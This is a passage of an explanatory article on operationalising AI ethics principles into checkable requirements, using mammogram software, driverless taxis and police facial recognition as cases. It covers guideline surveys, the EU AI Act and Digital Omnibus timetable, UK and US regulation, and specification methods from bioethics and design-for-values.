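# Turning AI principles into requirements in medicine, transport and policing: safety, human oversight, explainability and accountability

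## The shared principles and why they do not settle cases

AI ethics guidelines are documents in which governments, companies, professional bodies and campaign groups set out how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence. They usually centre on a short list of principles, which are general statements such as "AI should be safe" or "someone should be accountable for what an AI system does". The lists closely resemble one another, and few people object to anything on them, but they leave open what a particular hospital or police force has to do. Settling that takes requirements, which are statements about one kind of system in one setting, precise enough that someone can check whether the system and its users meet them. The work of getting from a principle to requirements, measures and tests is usually called operationalisation. Its results differ between medicine, transport and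 policing because each has its own purposes, professions, laws and institutions.

### What the guidelines agree on

In the best-known survey, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) gathered 84 guidelines, 88 per cent of them from after 2016, and sorted their ethical terms under eleven headings. Private companies had written 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. Transparency was the most common heading, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents, followed by justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, meaning the avoidance of harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The other six headings, from beneficence (41) down to solidarity (6), each appeared in fewer than half. The agreement is largely among rich countries. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the documents between them, and no African or South American country produced one of its own.

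The counts depend on how reviewers group the principles. Jobin and colleagues put safety under non-maleficence, explainability under transparency and accountability under responsibility, and had no heading for human oversight. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 major guidelines and generally counted a topic only where a document gave it a paragraph or more. By that rule, 17 guidelines covered accountability, 15 safety (together with cybersecurity), 12 human oversight and 10 explainability. Reviews also differ on how many principles the guidelines share. A table of earlier reviews in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) lists three for Hagendorff and ten for another team. The number of published sets of principles has kept growing, and *Responsible AI* (2026) puts it at over 160.

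Jobin and colleagues found that documents naming the same principle diverged on what it means, why it matters, which issues and people it concerns, and how to put it into effect. Few documents defined responsibility, for example. Some placed it on developers, some on designers, and others on "institutions" or "industry", and the documents differed on whether an AI system could itself bear it. On transparency, data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while the suggestions for technical solutions came mostly from companies. A hospital manager who had read all 84 documents would know that somebody must be responsible for the software in the screening clinic, but could not tell from them who that person or organisation is.

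Two lists from public bodies carry particular weight. The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel, in 2018. The panel's ethics guidelines of 2019 contain seven "requirements":

- human oversight, together with respect for people's ability to decide for themselves
- safety and technical reliability, including resistance to attack
- protection of privacy and sound management of data
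- transparency, which takes in explainability
- fair treatment, including accessibility and the avoidance of bias
- the good of society and of the environment
- accountability

Despite their name, these are as general as the principles on any other list. *Recital 27*, in the preamble to the EU's binding AI Act, accordingly describes them as "seven non-binding ethical principles" and as a basis for codes of conduct.

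The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) breaks the seven requirements down into questions for an organisation to ask itself. On oversight, the organisation states whether a person can intervene in every decision (human-in-the-loop), intervene during design and then monitor the running system (human-on-the-loop), or oversee the system's activity as a whole and decide against using it (human-in-command). It also states whether these people have been trained and whether there is a stop button. On safety, it states whether it has defined risks and risk levels for each use; on explainability, whether it has explained the system's decisions to users and checks that they understand them; and on accountability, whether independent third parties can audit the system. These questions bring the requirements closer to something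 a person could check, but they set no thresholds. An organisation that has defined its risk levels can answer yes wherever it has set them, and the group disclaims any guarantee that a system assessed with the list complies with the seven requirements.

The other list comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law and human rights, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Governments revised the text in 2023 and again in May 2024, by which time the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the EU. The Recommendation is a political commitment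 without legal force. It states that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety risks, and that people affected by an output should get plain information about how it came about "where feasible and useful". These qualifiers leave the difficult decisions open. For example, the text gives regulators neither an acceptable crash rate for driverless cars nor a method for choosing one.

### Three systems

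It is easier to see what the qualifiers hide by looking at actual systems. Software that reads mammograms analyses the X-ray images from a breast screening, normally two views of each breast. It scores how suspicious the examination looks and often marks regions that may show a cancer. Usually a radiologist sees this output and decides whether to call the woman back for more imaging or a biopsy. The woman can be harmed by a missed cancer, a false alarm, or treatment for a tumour that would never have troubled her. She has agreed to the screening, but the clinic may have told her little or nothing about the software.

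In a driverless taxi, software controls steering, braking and acceleration many times a second, using data from cameras, radar and, in most designs, laser sensors. No professional reviews the software's output before the car acts on it. Staff in a remote centre can usually advise a car that has got stuck, but they do not steer it through traffic. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers share the risk with passengers, although only the passengers booked the ride and accepted the company's terms.

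In live facial recognition, police point a camera at a street, and software converts each passing face into a string of numbers and compares it with a watchlist of images of people the police are looking for. If the similarity between two faces exceeds a chosen threshold, the software alerts an officer, who compares the images and decides whether to stop the person. A false match can lead officers to stop the wrong person, and a missed match may leave a dangerous person at large. Even without an error, the system takes biometric data from everyone who walks past. Police can put up signs, but walking past a sign is a much weaker form of consent than a patient gives, and most people on the watchlist would not want the system to identify them.

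The four principles of safety, human oversight, explainability and accountability apply to all three systems. The table shows the first question each principle raises.

| The system should be | Mammogram reader | Driverless taxi | Live facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | How many missed cancers, and how many needless recalls, are acceptable? | How often may it crash, and compared with which human drivers? | How many people may officers wrongly stop for each wanted person they find? |
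| Overseen | Does the radiologist judge the images before or after seeing the score? | Who can stop a car with nobody at the wheel? | What must an officer check between the alert and the stop? |
| Explainable | What in the image raised the score? | What had the sensors registered before the crash? | What can the officer tell the person about the reason for the stop? |
| Accountable | Who answers for a cancer that radiologist and software both missed? | Who answers for a traffic offence without a driver? | Who answers for putting someone on the watchlist? |

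The sectors also differ in who is harmed by errors and what kind of oversight is possible. In breast screening, missed cancers and false alarms both harm women who came hoping to benefit, so a screening programme can at least ask what balance they would choose. In street policing, a false alert harms a passer-by while the system's benefit goes to the public at large, so nobody can weigh the two on the passer-by's own behalf. Human-in-the-loop oversight suits radiologists and police officers, who have a decision to make and some time to make it, but it cannot work for a self-driving taxi because no one could approve each use of the brakes.

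All three systems are narrow AI, meaning that their makers built each one for a single defined task. A driverless car may contain very elaborate models and still be narrow, because it has one job. Users can prompt a general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to attempt almost any task. The provider (the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market) can state a narrow system's intended purpose, which covers the use, users and conditions the provider has in mind, so testers know which errors to count. With a general-purpose model, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) or the person typing sets much of the purpose. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes hospital products that write up consultations, draft referral letters and update patient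 records, and what counts as an error differs between these tasks. The OECD's 2024 revision, prompted partly by the spread of general-purpose models, added a passage on risks from uses outside a system's intended purpose.

### What medicine has around its principles

Most lists of AI principles closely resemble the one medicine has used for decades: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Doctors do manage to act on these principles. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that AI developers probably cannot do the same, because medicine supports its principles with four things that AI development lacks.

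Medicine has a common aim. Doctors disagree about what health is, but doctor and patient both want the patient to have it. Professional codes and regulation support this aim with fiduciary duties, which require doctors to put the patient's interests first. A software company owes such duties chiefly to its shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847, and later standards often came out of scandal. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such shared history, and the codes of the computing societies are short and rather theoretical.

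Another difference is that medicine has methods for translating its principles into practice. Ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents have turned the principles into hospital policy, so a doctor treating a patient seldom needs to reason from "avoid harm". The last difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim and lose the licence to practise, whereas in most countries a software engineer expelled from a professional society can go on working.

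Mittelstadt also argues that agreement on a principle does not extend to the requirements derived from it. Everybody may accept that facial recognition should be safe for the people it scans without accepting a rate of one false alert in a thousand faces, or one in ten thousand. Reasonable people can in good faith understand concepts such as fairness and dignity differently, and each understanding leads to different requirements. So every step from a general principle to a specific requirement needs its own justification.

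The comparison with medicine is limited because it sets one profession beside the whole of AI development, and people other than the developers often use AI systems. The system that reads mammograms is used by a radiologist, who has fiduciary duties, a professional history and a licence that can be revoked. A police force has no common aim with the person it stops, but it does answer to courts and the public, and Mittelstadt allows that public-sector systems may take on a commitment to public service from the institutions around them. The driverless taxi is perhaps the hardest case, as the company that develops the software often runs the cars as well, and no independent professional oversees how the software is used on the road. Regulation has also changed since 2019, when Mittelstadt could write that AI had no unified regulatory framework; the EU now has one. These points weaken the claim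 that the four supports are missing everywhere and strengthen the case for Mittelstadt's own recommendation to build up norms sector by sector from case studies of working systems.

### Tensions behind the agreement

Even in a profession with all four supports, the principles would still conflict with each other. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) takes an example from a House of Lords committee, which held that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Suppose a hospital is choosing between AI systems that read mammograms, and one finds more cancers but its makers cannot fully account for its scores. Under the committee's rule, the hospital would have to reject that system, and some women would die of cancers it would have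 caught. The hospital could avoid this by reading "satisfactory" loosely, but then the rule would no longer decide the case.

Whittlestone and colleagues use the word tension for any conflict between values where it seems necessary to give up some of one to get more of another, and they think ethicists should study tensions in preference to drawing up more lists. They name four as central:

- using data to improve services, against privacy and autonomy
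- making decisions more accurate, against fair and equal treatment
- personalising services, against solidarity and citizenship
- making life more convenient through automation, against self-actualisation and dignity

The tension over personalisation hardly arises in the three systems, but the other tensions do. Developers of software that reads mammograms need images from a great many patients. Facial recognition can be accurate on average but much less so for a group with few faces in the training data. Radiologists who rely on software may lose some of their skill.

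Some tensions are strict trade-offs and others reflect the present state of technology or society, and the remedies differ. The alert threshold in facial recognition involves both. For a given piece of software, a higher threshold means fewer false alerts but more missed matches, so someone has to choose between them. Whittlestone and colleagues regard such choices as political and in need of extensive public engagement, because cost-benefit analysis tends to hide value judgements in its numbers. Better software can reduce both kinds of error, so the police must also decide whether to use the current version now or wait for an improved one, though waiting has drawbacks too.

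People who sincerely share a principle can also disagree about how to apply it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking, among them law enforcement officers, commercial developers, researchers and staff of organisations that support survivors. Everyone in this field wants to stop exploitation, but investigators' institutions give priority to detection and evidence, while organisations that protect victims put safety and care first, so they can see different problems in the same software output. Features of escort advertisements that developers treat as signs of trafficking also occur in advertisements for consensual sex work, so people can disagree about whether a system that flags them protects people or exposes them to surveillance. Fourteen interviews cannot show how common such disagreements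 are, but they are evidence against the theory that principles fail only because companies adopt them cynically.

### What the principles are still good for

The critics still see value in the lists. Whittlestone and colleagues argue that principles condense complicated questions into a few elements that people from different fields can understand and accept, and that they can form the basis for professional codes, standards and regulation. Mittelstadt grants that they focus public debate on a common set of issues. Events partly support these views. The EU group's seven headings first appeared in an advisory document, were then turned into a set of practical questions, and were later included in the preamble of a statute. The OECD's governments have revised their text to make it more exact. Since 2024, the safety principle has included the ability to override, repair or safely decommission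 a system that risks causing undue harm.

Some evidence suggests that the vocabulary matches what people worry about. Nayan and colleagues collected posts from 14 medical communities on Reddit, from January 2020 to March 2026, and identified 6,514 that raised security, privacy or trust concerns about AI in healthcare. Human oversight appeared in 31.6 per cent of these posts and safety in a little over 29 per cent. Explainability appeared in only 8.6 per cent, although it falls under transparency, the most frequent heading in the guidelines. The researchers drew up the categories themselves and had a language model apply most of the labels, so part of the match comes from their method. The method less easily explains the low figure for explainability, which suggests that a principle's rank in a list is a poor guide to how much it matters in a given domain.

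The evidence that principles change what people do is much weaker. Hagendorff concluded that AI guidelines most often do not affect decisions in the field. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a major computing society, had little effect on the daily decisions of software engineers and students. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis of professional codes in general, which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations had made them part of their culture and enforced them.

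More precise principles would be easier to enforce, but they would apply less widely and attract less agreement. Whittlestone and colleagues mention the pledge by some companies not to develop technology for autonomous weapons. It is specific enough to hold the signatories to account, but it applies to only one sector, and many people in that sector reject it.

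## Finding out what the law of the domain already requires

Hospitals, carmakers and police forces had legal duties long before they had AI, and these duties already settle part of what a principle such as safety requires of them. So before interpreting a principle for a particular system, it makes sense to list the legal duties on those who make and use the system, the bodies that have to approve it, and the technical standards those bodies apply. The law may forbid the planned use, in which case the work ends there. More often it fixes some points, such as who must approve the software and on what evidence, and the principle needs interpreting only for the points the law leaves open.

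The EU's AI Act is a good example because it covers all three domains and treats each differently. Someone who read only its best-known list, the high-risk uses in Annex III, would find facial recognition but not the mammogram reader or the driverless taxi.

### Three routes through the AI Act

The Act bans a few practices, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, and leaves most other systems with light duties or none. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, gives the text as amended this year. A system is high-risk under Article 6(2) if its use appears in Annex III, unless that use poses no significant risk, as with narrow procedural tasks. A system is also high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by a law in Annex I that requires a third party to assess the product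 before sale.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep documentation and logs, inform deployers, allow for human oversight (Article 14), and achieve suitable accuracy and security. These requirements are more specific than a list of principles, but they contain few numbers. Article 9 requires providers to test the system against metrics and thresholds that they set beforehand to suit its intended purpose, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". It does not specify, for example, how many missed cancers would be acceptable.

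Live facial recognition takes the strictest route. Article 5 bans police from identifying people remotely by their biometric data, in real time and in publicly accessible places, unless this is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack
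- finding or identifying someone suspected of a serious crime

The last exception covers only the 16 kinds of offence listed in Annex II, such as terrorism and organised or armed robbery, and only where the maximum sentence is at least four years. Shoplifting is not listed, so a police force in the EU cannot put people on a live watchlist merely because it suspects them of shoplifting.

Even for a permitted purpose, a court or an independent authority must authorise each use in advance. In an emergency, officers can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if the application is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. The force must also have assessed the effect on fundamental rights. These exceptions exist only in member states that have passed a law allowing them, and that law may be stricter than the Act, so a police lawyer has to read it too.

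A use that Article 5 permits is still high-risk under Annex III. Searching recorded footage for a face after the event is also generally high-risk, though the ban on real-time use does not cover it. Annex III also lists other police tools, such as software that evaluates the reliability of evidence. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page explains this part of the list by citing the imbalance of power between police and public and the possibility of arrest.

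The mammogram reader is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act because it is covered by the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which is listed in Section A of Annex I. Under that regulation, software that informs a diagnosis generally needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Under the amended Article 43 (on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law), the provider follows the procedure in device law and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it, so the provider does not need two separate approvals. Providers may also put the documents for both laws into one file.

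Some hospital software takes the other route, through artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which includes systems for triaging emergency patients and for deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services. A triage system that is also a medical device falls under both headings. It goes through the device procedure, but its provider would be wise to plan for the earlier of the two starting dates.

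Driverless taxis are an unusual case because the EU's main vehicle regulations are in Section B of Annex I, and Article 2(2) exempts products in that section from nearly all of the AI Act. A car's driving software can therefore count as high-risk without its maker having to meet the high-risk requirements directly. The maker must instead comply with type approval, in which a national authority examines and certifies a vehicle design and the manufacturer then has to build every car to match. Under Article 109, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it writes new rules on AI safety components under the vehicle safety regulation. The road traffic entry in Annex III covers systems for managing traffic, not the cars themselves.

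| | Live facial recognition | Mammogram reader | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the Act | Article 5 and Annex III | Annex I, Section A | Annex I, Section B |
| High-risk requirements | Apply directly | Apply directly, within the device procedure | Reach the maker only through vehicle law |
| Main approval | Court or independent authority, for each live use | Notified body | Type-approval authority |
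| Starting date | Ban: 2 February 2025; high-risk requirements: 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 | None in the Act for the requirements themselves |

The route also affects what people can demand. The duty on public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights and the right to an explanation in Article 86 apply only to Annex III uses. A woman whose mammogram the software has scored gets neither from the AI Act and has to rely on medical and data protection law.

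### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products.

Sources differ on when the legislators adopted the regulation. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The vote record in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) confirms Parliament's date. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, the Journal published it on 24 July, and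 it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III requirements would have started to apply.

Someone planning for one of the three systems needs several other dates too:

- **1 August 2027:** the Commission must have published guidelines on combining the Act with product law.
- **28 January 2028:** notified bodies for medical devices must have applied for designation under the AI Act as well.
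- **2 August 2030:** providers and deployers must have brought older high-risk systems intended for public authorities into line.

The last date matters because older systems get generous treatment. If a provider sells a system before the high-risk requirements start to apply, the system has to meet them only once its design changes significantly. Selling one unit in time also exempts later units of the same type and model. A police force that buys facial recognition software in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years without meeting the high-risk requirements, although Article 5 would apply to the force throughout. For software that reads mammograms in a private clinic, the exemption may never end, though it may not last long if the maker keeps retraining the software.

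Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the changes as more cosmetic than real. In Raposo's view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus has merely given the EU more time. The legislators give a narrower explanation, saying they postponed the requirements because the standards, the guidance and many of the national authorities were not ready.

### The missing standards

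A harmonised standard is a technical document that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal has published the standard's reference, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the legal requirements it covers. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission asked the bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. As of October 2026, one harmonised standard existed, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and the rest were still in development.

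A quality management standard covers how a company operates, such as who signs off a design change and how staff handle complaints. It gives no method for measuring how often a mammogram reader misses a cancer, or for checking whether an officer can realistically overrule an alert. For risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, providers still have only the general wording of the Act. Two notified bodies could interpret "acceptable" differently, so one could pass software that the other fails. The Omnibus's preamble mentions the risk of divergent interpretation.

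The lack of standards also affects who assesses a product. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. A similar rule applies to facial recognition, where a provider without standards to follow needs an outside assessment. For now, some systems therefore get more outside scrutiny, but the assessors have no agreed standards to apply.

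The standards will probably leave some questions open when they arrive. A standards committee can settle how to measure a false alert rate, but deciding how many wrongful stops are tolerable remains a political choice.

### The dispute over medical devices

Medical devices might not stay in Section A of Annex I. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to Section B, as part of a revision of device law that is separate from the Omnibus. Like carmakers, makers of AI medical devices would then have to meet the Act's requirements only to the extent that the law for their own products adopted them. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that disagreement over Annex I also kept legislators from reaching the Omnibus deal they had expected in late April. They eventually moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A.

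The argument for moving medical devices is mainly that the AI Act duplicates device law. Under device law, the manufacturer of a mammogram reader must already manage risks, evaluate the software clinically, run a quality management system and report serious incidents, and a notified body checks this work. A second set of requirements adds paperwork and questions from assessors, and could delay software that finds cancers, without making any patient safer. The legislators partly accept this argument. They concede in the Omnibus's preamble that product law can in certain cases protect people as well as the AI Act does, or better, and they moved machinery because its rules might overlap with the Act's.

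The main argument against the move comes from the same preamble, which describes the Act's requirements as covering risks specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency, and as complementing product law without duplicating it. The Medical Device Regulation has no article on training data, for example. A clinical evaluation may reveal that the software misses more cancers in women with dense breasts, but only if it included enough of these women. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the provider to examine whether the training and test data represent the people on whom hospitals will use the system. The move would also affect hospitals, because device law is mostly about manufacturers, whereas the AI Act requires deployers to monitor how a high-risk system performs and to assign competent people to oversee it.

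The effect of moving medical devices to Section B would depend on the terms, and Section B now contains two sets. For machinery, the Commission must add requirements to machinery law that reflect those of the AI Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For vehicles, the Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account whenever it makes new rules. If devices moved on the machinery terms, manufacturers would keep most of their duties, but under device law, and the hospital's duties would still end. If they moved on the vehicle terms, patients could wait years for equivalent protection.

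As a compromise, the Omnibus adds Article 2(13), which requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's requirements can be limited because a law in Section A already gives equal or better protection. This seems the more defensible course because it tests the claim of duplication one requirement at a time. But it relies on the Commission meeting its deadline, and the history of the standards gives reason to doubt that it will.

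### Sector-by-sector regulation in the UK and the US

In 2023 the UK government decided against a general AI statute and instead published five principles, including safety, explainability and accountability, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates software that reads mammograms as a medical device. A separate committee advises on whether the national screening programme should use it, so software that can legally be sold may still not be approved for screening. Driverless cars have their own statute, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. For live facial recognition, police have relied on their common-law powers, within limits set by data protection, equality and human rights law.

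In the United States, the law is divided by product and by level of government. The Food and Drug Administration reviews mammogram software before sale, often by comparing it with a device already on the market. Carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the federal regulator can investigate afterwards and order recalls. States decide who may operate a driverless taxi, and in California a company needs permits from two agencies to carry paying passengers without a driver. The rules on police facial recognition come largely from the Constitution, state laws and city ordinances. Some cities have banned it, while others have no specific rule.

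Lawyers call the EU's approach horizontal, because one law covers many sectors, and the British and American approach sectoral. A sectoral system can use inspectors who already understand X-ray software or brakes, and it avoids the overlaps that the EU is now trying to remove. It works badly where the sector has no strong regulator. Medicine and transport had approval bodies that could take on AI, but policing had no such body for its equipment, and the AI Act adds most there. For vehicles, the EU is close to a sectoral system in practice. A hospital or a taxi company therefore learns little from knowing whether a country regulates horizontally, and still has to look up the rules for its own sector.

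### A checklist and some common mistakes

The following order works for most systems:

1. Write down the intended purpose, the users and the place of use.
2. Check whether any law forbids that use or allows it only under conditions.
3. Find the product law that applies, and the body that approves the product.
4. List the duties of the deployer and its staff, including those under data protection and equality law, professional rules and the law of negligence.
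5. Look up national and local law, which may be stricter.
6. For each technical standard, note whether it is in force, in draft or missing, and what it measures.
7. Put a date on every duty, taken from the official text.
8. Record what the law leaves open and who will decide it.

The law classifies how a technology is used, and many mistakes come from classifying the technology itself. Face-comparison software is not high-risk when it only confirms an officer's identity at a station door. It can be high-risk when a broadcaster uses it to search its archive for public figures, an example from the European Commission's *Biometrics* page. Article 5 bans police from using it to identify people on a street in real time, with some exceptions.

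Other mistakes come from relying on outdated texts. Until July 2026, the EU AI Act required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures that support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level. A hospital that copied its training policy from a 2025 guide would be following the old duty. It is equally wrong to assume that these systems are unregulated until the new dates, since device, vehicle and data protection law already apply to them.

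The most serious mistake is to assume that complying with the law satisfies the whole principle. Under Article 9, providers have to manage only the risks they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. If radiologists gradually lose the ability to read mammograms unaided, better software may do little about it, and the problem could grow even while the provider complies fully. Someone in the hospital still has to decide whether "safe" includes being able to screen when the software is down.

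## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be checked

The AI Act puts no figure on "acceptable" risk, so someone has to turn that word into a number or a procedure and be able to defend each step to people who would have chosen differently. The methods for doing this come mostly from medical ethics and engineering design. They can be illustrated with a sepsis alarm, software that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). It is a good example because the arithmetic can be done by hand, and because even a principle as plain as "do no harm" leads to two conflicting requirements.

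### Specifying a norm

The philosopher Henry Richardson gave the standard account in *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990). A norm is a general statement of what someone ought to do. Richardson compared three ways of using norms to decide a particular case.

In deduction, the norm is a rule and the case is an instance of it. The premises "doctors must not harm patients" and "a biopsy harms the patient" imply that doctors must not do biopsies, which is absurd. A different rule, that doctors must find out what is wrong with a patient, leads just as strictly to the opposite conclusion. Most of the work is making the rules precise and removing the conflicts between them, and deduction works only after someone has done this.

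In intuitive balancing, the doctor weighs the harm of the biopsy against the benefit and judges which matters more for the patient. This often leads to good decisions, but nobody else can inspect the weights, and the next doctor may use different ones. Richardson considered balancing too subjective for problems that people have to solve together. A software company, a hospital and a regulator have this difficulty because they cannot all rely on one doctor's intuition.

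Richardson proposed changing the norm by adding clauses about who must do what, to whom, when, where and how, until it is clear what the norm requires in this kind of case. For a woman with a suspicious lump, "doctors must protect patients from harm" might become "the clinic must offer her a biopsy within two weeks, explain the risks, and go ahead only if she agrees". The narrower norm specifies the original only if anyone who follows it thereby also does what the original required, and if each added clause is relevant to the original. A clause about the colour of ink on the consent form would fail the second condition.

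Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook made medicine's four principles famous, adopted specification but kept balancing. Their principles have no fixed ranking and bind only prima facie, so each holds unless another outweighs it in the case at hand. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) applies the same idea to technology, treating principles as reasons that count in favour of an action but can be outweighed by other reasons. In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms*, Beauchamp accepts that settling such conflicts requires judgement, but denies that the result is arbitrary as long as it stays within what the principles demand.

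Informed consent is probably the most fully specified principle in medicine. The Atlantic Council's *Getting from commitment to content in AI and data ethics* (2021) traces the steps. Respect for autonomy becomes a rule that patients must give informed consent, which requires that the doctor disclose the relevant information, that the patient understand it, and that the patient decide without undue influence. Ethics committees and professional bodies then work out what each condition takes in practice, such as how much a patient has to understand, and they reach different answers for emergency medicine and for a planned operation. Even these institutions are still revising the details decades later, so an AI developer is unlikely to be able to specify "explainability" in a single workshop.

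### Reflective equilibrium

Two hospitals could specify the same principle differently, and both versions could meet Richardson's conditions. The usual test for choosing between them is reflective equilibrium, which bioethics took from the political philosopher John Rawls. People compare the specified norm with their firmest judgements about particular cases, with their other norms and with the facts. Where these clash, they revise whichever has the weakest support, continuing until the whole set is coherent.

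Suppose a hospital decides that a sepsis alarm is safe if it detects 80 per cent of cases. The hospital then learns that most of the missed cases are cancer patients whose immune systems have been weakened by chemotherapy. The staff are more confident that this is wrong than that 80 per cent was the right threshold, so they add a separate minimum detection rate for cancer patients. If a firm judgement turns out to rest on a mistake, such as a doctor's distrust of all alarms because of one bad product, they revise the judgement instead of the requirement.

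How much protection this gives depends on what is compared. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, distinguish a narrow version, which looks for coherence between data and theory, from a wide one that also includes moral principles, relevant facts and other people's moral experience. Some bioethicists also hold a few principles nearly fixed and build the rest around them. Arras (2010), in *Notes to Theory and Bioethics*, points out that Beauchamp and Childress treat the basic rules of common morality as foundational in a way that Rawls's considered judgements are not. This matters in practice for a hospital, because if everything is open to revision, "do no harm" could be revised too.

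*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) concludes that the common complaint that AI principles are too abstract is an argument for specifying them. It also accepts that a framework of principles can organise people's decisions but cannot make them, because people reach requirements by judging what a principle means in a given setting.

### The values hierarchy

Engineers have the same problem when a client asks for something "safe" or "sustainable". *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) summarises the values hierarchy, a tool Van de Poel proposed for this problem in 2013. The hierarchy has values at the top, norms below them that express what respecting a value means in a given context, and design requirements at the bottom.

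The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) reports an example from a lecture on housing for laying hens. The value is animal welfare. One norm under it is that a hen should have enough living space, and the requirements under that norm include at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen. Unlike welfare itself, floor space can be checked with a tape measure.

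Two questions connect the levels. To move up a level, the designer asks "for the sake of what?" The floor area is for the sake of living space, which is for the sake of welfare. If nobody can answer, the original reason for the requirement probably no longer applies. To move down a level, the designer asks "what counts as achieving it?" *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019) describes this as a "counts-as" relation that holds only in a context. For these hens, 450 square centimetres counts as enough space.

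Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, list four ways a lower item can serve a higher one: as a means to it, as a goal that contributes to it, as something that makes it possible without contributing directly, or as the removal of an obstacle. For a sepsis alarm, sounding early is a means to prompt treatment, while silencing other beeping machines removes an obstacle. Like van de Poel, they stress that none of these links is a deduction. A norm that fits one setting may be irrelevant in another, and anyone can dispute a link. Drawing the hierarchy helps people see which link they are disputing.

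Before designers turn a value into requirements, they have to decide what they mean by it, which Van de Poel calls conceptualisation. If they skip this step, they can write good requirements for the wrong idea of the value. If privacy in a health app means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control, the app needs a screen on which users choose who sees what. If it means that information should flow only where people expect it to, so that a doctor sees it but an employer does not, the designers have to build those expectations into how the app shares data.

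*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) extends the hierarchy into software. It formally defines each normative goal and breaks it into tasks that the system carries out while running, with preconditions and triggering events. This suits a goal such as obtaining a patient's consent before measuring vital signs, but it is harder to see how a formal definition would help with "nurses should not be overwhelmed".

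### Purpose, lifecycle and balance

An organisation that uses a hierarchy still has to decide who should draw it up and when in a project. Taddeo and colleagues wrote their method for armed forces, using the UK Ministry of Defence's AI principles. They assign the work to an independent ethics board that includes outside experts and representatives of the people affected. The board takes three steps.

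The board begins by choosing a level of abstraction, which means deciding which features to examine and for what purpose. An engineer who studies a car's airflow and a customer who likes its colour observe the same car at different levels. For ethics, the board examines the stages of a system's life, who is accountable for each one, and what could go wrong. The model in the paper has six stages: procurement, design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. The board overlooks risks if the model has too few stages, but too many make the guidelines unusable because it has to apply every principle so often.

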